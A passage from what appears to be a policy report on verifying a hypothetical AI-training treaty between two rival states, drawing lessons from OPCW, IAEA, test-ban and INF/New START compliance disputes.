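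The team could not examine the cylinders themselves. Syria had kept them, saying it needed them for its own investigation, and told the OPCW in July 2021 that they had been destroyed. It refused the team access to the site and never shared the results of its investigation. In Kafr Zeita, by contrast, the fact-finding mission had obtained the remains of the cylinder in April 2017 and stored them at the OPCW. Years later, the team could still measure them and look for chlorine damage in the paint and the brass valve (OPCW, 2026).

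### Syria after Assad

President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. The new authorities, led by former rebels, let the attribution team into the country for the first time and gave it documents on Kafr Zeita. They also helped other inspectors look for what Assad's government had left out of its declaration.

The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) counts more than 100 suspected locations in addition to the 26 Syria had declared. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The attack killed roughly 1,400 people, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026).

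The Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, with 67 states sponsoring the decision (DW). By September, inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, and Syria had reported another production facility, according to ThePrint. In November the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, praised the country's cooperation (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

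The discoveries confirm what the Secretariat had said for years, that Syria's declaration was incomplete. They also make the old government's blanket denials much harder to believe, though they do not prove who dropped the cylinders on Douma. Russia's delegate told the Security Council in June that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", and questioned how quickly it was assigning blame. A sceptic could also point out that the new government fought the old one and has its own reasons to expose it. The OPCW can partly answer this with samples it took itself, including some from buried barrels in which laboratories found chemical warfare agents.

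Cooperation has not solved every custody problem either. The authorities reported 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo to the Secretariat, but the cylinders then disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. This evidence emerged only because the government changed, more than a decade after Syria joined the Convention, and State A and State B could not plan on such a change.

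### What exact arithmetic would remove

If State A and State B specify the arithmetic before training, anyone with the same inputs can exactly reproduce their referee's result. Such reproducibility would have helped much more with some of the objections over Syria and Salisbury than with others.

| Objection | Kind | Equivalent from State A or State B | Would exact recomputation remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
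| The laboratory found a different chemical | Chemistry | The referee got the wrong output | Yes, for anyone who has the inputs |
| The traces are too faint to mean anything | Chemistry | The difference is only rounding | Yes |
| The accused cannot test the samples | Custody | Outsiders cannot see the disputed numbers | Only if the states release them |
| The samples passed through unreliable hands, or someone staged the attack | Custody | The records do not describe the real training run | No |
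| The investigators exceeded their powers | Mandate | The treaty did not allow this check | No |
| Managers ignored inspectors who disagreed | Staff | The secretariat hid doubts about its ruling | For the calculation, but not for judgments about its cause |

Evidence could be considerably more accessible in a dispute over AI training than in one over chemical weapons. Each laboratory test uses up part of a sample, but a referee can copy a file as often as it likes. If the parties narrow their dispute to a single entry in a matrix product, State A could probably publish the inputs without revealing much about its model. Governments that abstained over Salisbury had to decide whom to believe, but here they could check the calculation themselves. The record format would have to let State A prove that the published numbers belong to the disputed step without disclosing the rest.

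Exact arithmetic would also reduce the need for anonymous laboratories. Pressuring one laboratory achieves little if ten others can show that its answer is wrong, so the referee could name everyone who repeated the calculation. Where confidential files limit the work to a few approved teams, the referee could copy the OPCW's use of control samples by giving the teams some training intervals with deliberate errors. Publishing a hash of the list of errors beforehand would prevent a repeat of the argument over 3Q.

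Disputes over AI training would also raise claims of staged evidence, though the roles might change. In Douma, the accused said that others had fabricated evidence of guilt. State A would have more reason to fabricate evidence of innocence, by producing a false training history that passes every replay. The attribution team answered the bleach theory by looking for a side effect that a forger would struggle to reproduce. Tests of whether a checkpoint has memorised its most recent examples follow the same reasoning, but they have much less experimental support than the phenol chemistry the team relied on.

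The two cylinders also show the risk of leaving the only evidence with the accused state. If State A deleted or lost a checkpoint, a commitment could not restore it. An encrypted copy held outside State A's territory would help if the treaty also specified who held the key and when State A had to release it.

Objections to the mandate are probably the hardest to answer once raised, but also the easiest to prevent. The OPCW's member states gave it the power to name perpetrators 21 years after the Convention took effect, by a divided vote during a war. An AI treaty could give the referee a permanent mandate from the start. State A could still reject a ruling, but it would have a weaker case that the referee had no right to make one.

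Disagreement among staff needs a procedure too. Two inspectors who computed the same matrix product would have little to argue about, but they might well disagree about whether a wrong bit was an accident. If the secretariat published signed dissents and its replies with its findings, governments could weigh them before voting. The Douma dissents reached the public through leaks, and the OPCW devoted much of its response to who had been entitled to speak.

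## How the nuclear agency turns inspectors' findings into a board's judgment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly using their nuclear material to make them. Its inspectors answer technical questions, such as when a laboratory separated a batch of plutonium. Only the agency's 35-state Board of Governors can formally find that a country has broken its obligations. The proposed AI agency with a 15-member Council would divide the work in much the same way. In 1992 the IAEA's laboratory results contradicted North Korea's account of how it had made its plutonium, a case similar to an AI training record that fails a replay.

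### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The IAEA's Statute and each country's safeguards agreement with the agency set out the procedure. The Statute, in force since 1957, created the agency and its organs. The safeguards agreements required by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty follow a standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153.

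Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General", who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the country to put things right and informs all member states, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board's own penalties are mild. It can stop nuclear assistance and ask for equipment back, and if it recommends suspending a persistent violator, the General Conference of all members can do so by a two-thirds vote. A country that gets no help from the agency has little to fear from these penalties. Heavier sanctions must come from the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them.

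Most discrepancies never reach the agency's board. An IAEA account from 1993 describes mistakes in countries' reports as common and adds that closer investigation normally clears them up.

The outgoing Board chooses 13 of the 35 members, mostly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 by region. Each member has one vote and none has a veto. A finding needs a majority of the members present and voting.

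The Board also has to decide what counts as non-compliance, because neither document defines it. Fisher and Mayhew (2023), in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements*, note that the word does not appear in INFCIRC/153, and that negotiators removed a reference to compliance from an early draft. They suspect the omission was deliberate and see some use in it, because the six cases that the Board had reported to the Security Council by the time they wrote had little in common. A definition that forced the Board to treat Iraq and Romania alike, for example, would have been a bad one. Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, while Romania's new government asked for an inspection of its own country in 1992 because it suspected that the Ceaușescu regime had hidden a small amount of plutonium work.

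The drawback is that the Board can go easy on some countries. Fisher and Mayhew mention states that the Board did not report to the Security Council even though they had violated their agreements, apparently because they cooperated, cleared up the matter quickly, or did not worry the Board's members much. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* takes the stricter view that a clear definition of non-compliance is essential. State A and State B would probably want one too, at least for anything a computer can check, since each will suspect that the other has more allies on any board that judges them.

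### What arbitrators may not decide

Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the Board can act if it concludes that inspectors are "not able to verify" that a country has kept all its nuclear material out of weapons. It does not have to establish that the country diverted any. Before acting, the Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the country "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. This puts most of the burden on the accused country. A similar clause in an AI treaty would allow a finding against State A if it had lost the checkpoints for a disputed interval, even if it had not cheated. Fisher and Mayhew consider "not able to verify" too broad to define non-compliance. In an active war zone, for example, inspectors cannot verify much, and the country may not be to blame.

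A country that disagrees with the agency is entitled to consultations under paragraph 20, and under paragraph 21 it can bring a question to the Board and join the discussion there. Under paragraph 22, either side can demand arbitration. The country and the agency each name one arbitrator, and these two choose a chairman. If 30 days pass without an appointment, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make it. Two of the three arbitrators must agree, and their decision binds both sides. Neither of the two draft AI treaties offers an accused state a process as independent as this.

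But paragraph 22 excludes any dispute over "a finding by the Board under paragraph 19", or over action the Board takes in response to such a finding. Arbitrators may therefore rule on what the agreement means, but not on whether the Board was right to conclude that the agency could not rule out diversion. According to Fisher and Mayhew, the agency's staff proposed this exception, and governments accepted it because they did not want arbitration to weaken the agency's power to judge non-compliance.

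Read strictly, the exception is narrower and covers only findings under paragraph 19. A Board could find that a country had refused to cooperate without making a finding about diversion, and the country might then argue that it still had a right to arbitration. Fisher and Mayhew treat the exception as covering non-compliance in general. No arbitrator has ruled on the point, because neither the agency nor any country has invoked the arbitration clause. The Statute sends disputes about its own interpretation to the International Court of Justice, but only states can be parties to a case there, so a country cannot sue the agency.

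A state also cannot use arbitration to delay action. Under paragraph 18, the Board can declare a step "essential and urgent" and demand that the state take it at once, even if a dispute is already under way.

So a country that believes the agency's laboratory made a mistake can appeal only to the governments that voted against it. This is defensible for nuclear material. Appointing three arbitrators could take two months, long enough to move or hide a great deal of plutonium, and the arbitrators would have no special authority on whether the agency knows enough to rule out diversion, which is a matter of judgment. The arrangement would make much less sense for a one-step check, which outsiders could repeat in an afternoon. An AI treaty could reverse the IAEA's exception by letting State A appeal to independent experts over the calculation, with a deadline of a few days.

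### Dating North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and in May the country sent the agency its first report on its nuclear material. The report listed a "radiochemical laboratory", which was really a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used reactor fuel and separate the plutonium. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had extracted this from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) gives a detailed account.

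Plutonium contains a kind of clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, turns into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so freshly separated plutonium contains almost none, and the amount then grows at a known rate. After t years,

americium-241 / plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(t/14.3) − 1

This comes to about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. Plutonium from a single operation should all have the same age. The North Korean samples contained different amounts of americium, and according to IPPNW (2023), the agency concluded that the plant had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea denied it.

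The agency had a second test that did not depend on dating the material. Fuel that stays longer in a reactor builds up more of the heavier plutonium isotopes, and reprocessing leaves traces of plutonium in the waste. If the separated plutonium and the waste come from the same fuel, their plutonium isotopes should match. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) states that the plutonium fit neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste.

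The reasoning is very close to that of a replay. North Korea declared a history and handed over materials that should have resulted from it. The agency worked out what those materials would look like if the history were true, and the actual materials did not match.

State A would be in a stronger position than North Korea was, because it might forge its checkpoints, whereas North Korea could not change the rate at which plutonium decays. The nearest equivalent to the americium clock would be commitments that another party dated during training.

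The laboratory results showed that the declared history was false, but not what had really happened. The undeclared plutonium might have amounted to grams or to kilograms, and a bomb takes kilograms. Likewise, a mismatch at step 63,418 would not show whether State A had made its batches 30% larger or had trained on forbidden data. A referee would need more records to find out, and State A could refuse to provide them.

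### Two camouflaged buildings

The agency looked for its answer at two structures that North Korea had not declared but that appeared in satellite images supplied by the United States. Both were of a type normally used to store nuclear waste and were camouflaged with planted trees. Waste from undeclared reprocessing would have helped inspectors estimate how much plutonium was missing.

Inspectors had briefly visited one of the sites in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building under military control. Later information suggested that it had another level below ground. On 9 February 1993, after months of meetings and requests for records, Director General Hans Blix formally asked for access to both sites. North Korea refused, partly on the grounds that the sites were military and that the request relied on information from a third party. The agency replied that military sites were not exempt,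 and that it could not ignore the images because its own analysis of the samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's report.

This seems the best available way to handle evidence from intelligence services. The laboratory results gave inspectors a reason to look further, and the images showed them where. Neither the agency nor the Board had to treat an American photograph as proof of a violation. A referee could likewise treat a tip from State B as grounds for visiting an undeclared data centre, but never for a finding.

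Even true tips can make an inspectorate one-sided, because the countries with the best intelligence services will always have more influence over which suspicions it investigates. North Korea had no spy satellites to direct inspectors to its rivals' secrets. The United States and China would be more evenly matched, but a smaller state in a dispute with either of them would have the same complaint as North Korea.

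Blix took the matter to the Board on 22 February. Three days later, the Board declared access to the sites essential and urgent, which prevented North Korea from using arbitration to delay the inspection. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and four days later it accused some agency officials of joining a "plot" by a hostile power. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and, separately, that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The second finding ruled out arbitration even on the narrow reading of paragraph 22.

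The Security Council voted 13 to 0 on 11 May, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to invite North Korea to meet its obligations. It imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect, but kept obstructing inspectors. In May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor in such disorder that the agency could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history. The Board cut off technical assistance in June, and North Korea left the agency three days later.

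The United States and North Korea eventually negotiated a settlement without resolving the original question. Under their Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two modern reactors. Inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the two waste sites. Fischer explains that Washington decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, as long as the North separated no more. In a report for the Board's January 2003 meeting, the IAEA said it still could not verify the 1992 declaration. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

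The agency's analysis exposed North Korea's false declaration, and the Board acted on it within weeks, but neither the agency nor the Board could force North Korea to give inspectors the access they wanted.

### Iran and evidence it could not see

Iran's case began with activities that it had concealed for many years and had largely acknowledged by September 2005, when the Board found it in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. In February 2006, the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report the matter to the Security Council. Russia and China voted in favour. The Security Council imposed several rounds of sanctions in the following years.

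The Board waited more than four months to report non-compliance, although under the Statute it "shall report" it. In the more recent case it waited almost 15 months. According to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, the report required a separate resolution. Governments can use such a delay to bargain, since the accused still has something to lose, but the delay also makes the report look like a punishment whose timing depends on politics.

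Intelligence evidence has been a much larger issue in Iran's case than in North Korea's. From 2005 the agency received documents from member states about alleged research on nuclear warheads. Iran called them forgeries and complained that it could not examine the originals, because the governments that supplied them limited what the agency could show. In 2018, Israeli agents removed a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel shared material from it with the agency. Iran has dismissed that material as fabricated too.

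Iran's complaint about the originals is fair whether or not the documents are genuine, because a country cannot easily show that a file is false without seeing it. A treaty between State A and State B could require the referee to disclose any document on which a finding relies. State B would then withhold some true information to protect its sources, and some violations might go unpunished. That is probably acceptable when the finding could lead to sanctions or worse, and State B could still use its secret material to suggest where inspectors should look.

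In the latest investigation, the agency again had its own physical evidence, traces of uranium that inspectors found at places Iran had never declared. USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* dates the investigation to 2018 and names two sites, Turquzabad and Varamin, about which questions remained open in 2024. The traces may come from a secret weapons programme that Western governments believe Iran ran until 2003. Iran denies it ever sought nuclear weapons.

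### From the vote of June 2025 to the war

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in 20 years. The text, quoted by MyJoyOnline from a Reuters report, cites Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). If "present and voting" has its usual meaning, which excludes abstentions, four votes in favour would have been enough.

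Iran called the resolution political and announced a new enrichment facility "in a secure location", as Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reported. That day it declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the agency, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. Over 12 days, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

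The Board had not authorised any use of force, and Israel must have prepared an operation of that size well before the vote. Still, a government deciding whether to admit inspectors will notice that Israel attacked the day after the Board's finding, and that the United States sponsored the resolution and then joined the attack.

After the finding, Britain, France and Germany restored earlier UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025 through a mechanism linked to the 2015 nuclear deal. The mechanism restores sanctions unless the Security Council votes to keep them suspended, so a veto cannot stop them. Russia and China deny that the sanctions are valid. States A and B could similarly agree that a failed check automatically triggers certain consequences, such as extra monitoring, unless a council votes to prevent them.

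Inspections had resumed only in part by November 2025, when the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that inspectors were back at many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA (2025)). The Board then passed a resolution demanding full compliance, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how to resume safeguards at the bombed sites, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the Board ordered Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium (Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026)). In September, more than six months into the new war, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N.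 nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

In November 2026 the agency knew very little about what remained of Iran's nuclear program. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that its inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant during the previous quarter. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) puts Iran's last known stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should check such material every month but have not seen it since June 2025. The agency also did not know where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

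The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and point out that inspectors have long been ready to return. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, answers that this reverses cause and effect (PressTV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). At the end of November, Iran's nuclear chief ruled out inspections of the attacked sites until the agency condemned the strikes (PressTV, *Iran’s nuclear chief*, 2026). Iran is right that it could not safely host inspectors during an air campaign, but this does not explain why it has sent no written account of what happened to the uranium.

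Fear of another attack might explain it, because an attacker could use such an account to choose targets. Iran has complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and has stressed that the agency must keep its information confidential. State A would have a similar worry, because a register of its data centres would be useful to air forces as well as inspectors, and the draft AI treaties would permit attacks on hardware in some circumstances. A treaty that forbade attacks on declared sites while a dispute was pending would at least give State A a reason to keep its register complete.

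### Whether the Board's vote helps

Five resolutions on Iran since 2024 give some idea of how governments see the procedure:

| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2024 | Censured Iran for failing to cooperate | 20 | 2 | 12 | USIP |
| 12 June 2025 | Found non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | UN Geneva |
| 20 November 2025 | Demanded full compliance | 19 | 3 | 12 | Arms Control Today |
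| 10 June 2026 | Ordered Iran to declare its uranium | 21 | 3 | 10 | Dawn |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

Supporters of the Board can argue that a vote makes technical findings usable. A foreign minister can do little with an americium ratio, but can act on a formal finding by a body that dozens of governments have given that task. Unlike a laboratory, the Board can also distinguish a bookkeeping error from a weapons programme. In September 2026, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) praised the agency's work as "professional, independent and impartial". Support for the resolutions has grown since the attacks, but the votes are not strictly comparable because the Board's membership changes every year.

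Iran sees the same votes as evidence that its enemies have turned the agency into a weapon. Najafi called the September resolution a "political tool" that had ruined confidence in the agency's impartiality. The same four Western governments sponsored all five resolutions, and Russia and China opposed every one. One of the sponsors was at war with Iran during the last vote, and the Statute did not require it to abstain.

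Both readings have some merit, but Iran's objection is much stronger against the Board than against the inspectors. A hostile state sponsoring a resolution cannot make a laboratory find uranium particles by voting, but it can decide when the Board takes up the result and what the resolution demands. The claim that votes make findings usable holds only to the extent that the great powers agree. The Board's report of 2006 led to sanctions because Russia and China went along with it. Twenty years later they did not, and better laboratory work would hardly have changed their minds.

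The agency's confidentiality rules make it harder to keep the inspectors' reputation separate from the Board's. INFCIRC/153 forbids the agency to publish most of what it learns, and the agency's reports on Iran often reach the public through journalists who have seen confidential copies. Governments outside the Board can read the resolutions but cannot repeat the analysis behind them. The Board also votes on the facts and the response together, so nobody can tell from the vote whether the eight members that abstained in September doubted the evidence or thought a report to the Security Council would make the war worse.

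An AI council would avoid this ambiguity if it left the facts to its secretariat and voted only on the response. China or the United States could then oppose sanctions on a friendly state without having to pretend that a checkpoint had passed its replay.

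## Arms control agreements that had no referee

An agreement can also omit formal findings and let each state judge from the evidence it receives whether another has cheated. Washington and Moscow did this in their nuclear missile treaties, and under the nuclear test ban, governments interpret the monitoring data themselves. By contrast, the chemical weapons inspectorate and the IAEA's Board issue their own findings.

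### A data centre that gives no verdict

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network that will have 337 facilities when complete. The stations record shock waves in the ground and sound waves in the sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

All measurements go to the International Data Centre, also in Vienna. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, computers work out which signals belong to the same event and send member states a list of events after one hour, with fuller lists after four and six hours. Analysts then check the results and issue a reviewed bulletin within two days. Members can also get all the raw data, which carry time stamps and digital signatures to expose tampering.

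The treaty text, reprinted in CTBTO (2023), makes the final judgement on the nature of any event "the responsibility of States Parties". The centre applies agreed criteria to screen out events that look natural or non-nuclear, and quantifies how well each event meets them. A government can also have the centre apply different criteria, or install its own software there. The output then counts as that government's product, so the centre does not have to defend it.

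### An announced test and an alleged one

On 3 September 2017, 36 seismic stations detected a tremor at North Korea's nuclear test site. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) reports that members received the data immediately and the first automatic analysis about an hour later. By 5 September, analysts had used data from 131 stations to raise the estimated magnitude from 5.8 to 6.1 and narrow the location to 109 square kilometres, less than the 1,000 square kilometres that an inspection under the treaty may cover.

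The CTBTO considered the 2017 event in North Korea consistent with a man-made explosion, but would not classify it as nuclear without radioactive traces. In April 2018 it said it had detected none from the test. South Korea's detectors found the radioactive gas xenon-133 nine times on land and four times at sea, and by 13 September 2017 its nuclear safety commission had attributed the gas to the test, according to Reuters' *South Korea confirms traces of radioactive gas from N. Korea's nuclear test*. The UN Security Council had tightened sanctions by then.

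This was an easy case because North Korea had announced the test. In February 2026 a US official accused China of secretly conducting one on 22 June 2020. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, first said that the network had detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear test (CTBTO (2026)). Eleven days later he added that it had recorded two very small tremors, 12 seconds apart, and that nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone (CTBTO (2026)). The tremors were far below about 500 tonnes of TNT, the smallest nuclear explosion the network can identify. The two statements are compatible, but anyone who read only the first might have thought it cleared China.

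Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* why the data could not settle the matter. Washington says China muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In hard rock, this can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-tonne blast would look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR analysed the signal independently and could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. In September, Washington was still quietly discussing its doubts with Beijing, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

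The treaty contains a procedure for such cases. Any member could request an inspection, and the accused would have 72 hours to explain itself. The 51-member Executive Council would decide within 96 hours of the request, and approval would need 30 votes. The accuser and the accused could join the discussion without voting. Inspectors would arrive within six days of the request, and any who disagreed with their colleagues could attach their observations to the report. The Council would then consider whether anyone had broken the treaty.

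The test ban would have something like a referee if it were in force, but it still needs nine ratifications, including those of the United States and China. By not ratifying it, the two governments that disagree about the tremors have both helped to prevent inspections.

### Commissions of two governments

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It set up a Special Verification Commission, where government delegations met if either side asked. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took part alongside Russia.

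Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016) quotes the commission's mandate to "resolve questions relating to compliance" and agree on ways to make the treaty work better. The commission had no neutral chairman and could not outvote either side, so it could decide only what both accepted.

New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a similar body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. American and Russian officials used it to settle practical questions, such as how to conduct inspections, and to discuss whether the treaty covered a new type of weapon. Neither treaty gave an outsider the power to break a deadlock. A dissatisfied government could keep talking, accept the uncertainty, take countermeasures or withdraw.

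Having no referee worked well enough while both sides wanted the INF Treaty and could see much of the same evidence. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, exchanged detailed data, inspected each other's declared sites and kept monitors outside a missile factory in each country. The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in May 2001. The treaty later collapsed in a dispute over missile tests that began several years after those inspections ended.

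### The dispute over the 9M729

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that American officials raised their concerns with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused it in July 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. They did not name the missile or publish their evidence. Russia denied the charge and complained about the lack of detail.

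The commission's meeting in November 2016 was its first since 2003, according to *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week* (Tabirian, 2016). The two sides made no progress there. A year later, a US official publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was within the limit.

The American case combined two kinds of test. The treaty allowed a state to test a long-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy it on ships or aircraft. According to a November 2018 briefing by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 from a mobile one. Either test might look legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop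 a missile the treaty banned.

| Point in dispute | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the 9M729 | Between 500 and 5,500 km | At most 480 km |
| Long flights from a fixed launcher | The missile was the 9M729 | The tests complied with the treaty |
| Evidence | Russia had received the makers' names, test coordinates and test history | The United States had not proved its case |
| Remedy | Destroy the missiles, launchers and supporting equipment | Show the missile, in return for a demonstration at the US launchers in Romania |
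| Counter-charge | The launchers in Romania were legal | They could fire banned cruise missiles |

The argument over the tests eventually became quite narrow. According to the Carnegie Moscow Center, the United States disclosed the date and place of a launch at the commission's meeting in December 2017, and Russia cited the exception for missiles not intended for use on land. In January 2019, a Russian general said that all surface-to-surface missiles tested at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed within the limit. Podvig (2019) pointed out in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* that the general's table left out naval missiles, so his statement may not have covered them.

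Much therefore depended on which missile Russia had fired from the fixed launcher. A referee with access to Russia's flight data or American tracking data might have been able to identify it. Podvig wanted Washington to say explicitly which Russian statement was false, but did not expect it to. Washington may have held back partly because, according to Coats's briefing, Russia kept asking for information that would help it work out how the United States had detected the tests.

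In Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not fly far enough to break the treaty. The United States refused, arguing that an inspection could not confirm the missile's range. The objection had some merit, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, and a 480-kilometre flight would not prove that the tank was empty at the end. However, closely examining the missile's weight and fuel capacity would have allowed a better estimate, so the offer was probably worth pursuing. A week later, Russia showed foreign military attachés only the missile's container and launcher, and American and NATO officials did not attend.

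President Trump had already announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty. By late 2018, according to Coats, Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, both countries suspended participation, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

The American account seems more likely, since Russia did not admit that the missile existed until Washington named it. Ukraine said in 2025 that Russia had fired 9M729s at it, one of them over more than 1,200 kilometres. If so, the missile can now fly much further than Russia claimed, though this does not prove what happened in tests a decade earlier. A ruling might not have saved the treaty, because the United States also wanted to be free to match China's missiles, but it could have given other governments a better basis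 for judging the dispute than two conflicting statements.

### How New START ended

New START's commission failed because Russia stopped attending. The United States and Russia had suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia called off a commission meeting planned for November 2022 in Cairo. In January 2023 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to hold the meeting. President Putin suspended Russia's participation the following month. The United States said the suspension had no legal effect, but nobody had the authority to rule on that.

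The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement, as StratNews Global reported. The commission ended at the same time. The two countries had already used the only extension the treaty allowed, so they would need a new agreement to restore its limits and inspections.

### What State A and State B could borrow

An AI treaty could have a data centre like the one in Vienna for the nuclear test ban treaty. It would collect whatever State A can safely disclose, such as dated commitments, chip counts and electricity readings, and send the same files to every member. State B and governments with no stake in the dispute could each analyse the files with their own software.

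This works best when State A can release everything needed for the check, such as the inputs to a single disputed entry in a matrix product. If the states had agreed beforehand on the exact arithmetic, every government could compute the answer itself, and nobody would need to issue a ruling.

Evidence is harder to collect about AI training than about nuclear tests. Shock waves cross borders, and Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan recorded the tremors in China. A training run sends out no comparable signal, so detailed evidence of what the chips did has to come from State A's files or from devices on its premises. State B would have far fewer independent measurements to help it detect false evidence.

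Letting a government install its own software at the data centre looks promising for secret files. State B could write a test for forged training histories, and the centre could run it on State A's checkpoints and return only the result. But State A would worry that the program might hide pieces of the model in its answer, so it would want to inspect the program and restrict the answer to pass or fail. Because State B couldn't see the files, it would have to trust whoever ran the test. The centre would then be doing more than distributing evidence, and the states would again have to choose a referee.

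Without such a test, a dispute over secret records could easily end as the 9M729 dispute did. State A would refuse to show its checkpoints, and State B would refuse to reveal how its intelligence services had learned of the larger batches. Each could have a legitimate reason. A joint commission could help the two governments correct misunderstandings and agree on technical details, but it could do little if both withheld the decisive evidence.

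Delay would do more damage in a dispute over AI training than it did in the missile dispute. Almost five and a half years passed between the first American complaint and Trump's announcement. In that time, State A could finish about 22 consecutive 90-day training runs. If the computation used for frontier models kept doubling every six months, it would grow roughly 1,800-fold over the same period, and the original run would hardly matter by then.

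The states could attach an automatic consequence to a deadlock. If they had not settled a complaint within 30 days, for example, State A might have to pause its large training runs for another 30. That would discourage stalling, but it would also let State B interrupt State A's training with invented complaints. Under the test-ban treaty, the Council could make a state pay for an abusive inspection request or suspend its right to make more, whereas a two-state commission could not punish State B without State B's consent.

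A fixed allowance of complaints would need no judge. With two complaints a year, State B could pause State A's training for at most 60 days. If State A were guilty, it might accept the pauses and keep its records closed, so the allowance would have to be large enough to make that unattractive and small enough for an honest state to tolerate.

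## Hardware that both rivals could trust to run the check

When a test runs on State A's secret files, State B has to trust whoever operates the computer. The two states could try to replace the operator with a closed machine that checks the files and shows only a pass or a fail. State B would have to believe that the machine computes correctly and that State A cannot force a pass, and State A would have to believe that the machine reveals nothing except the result.

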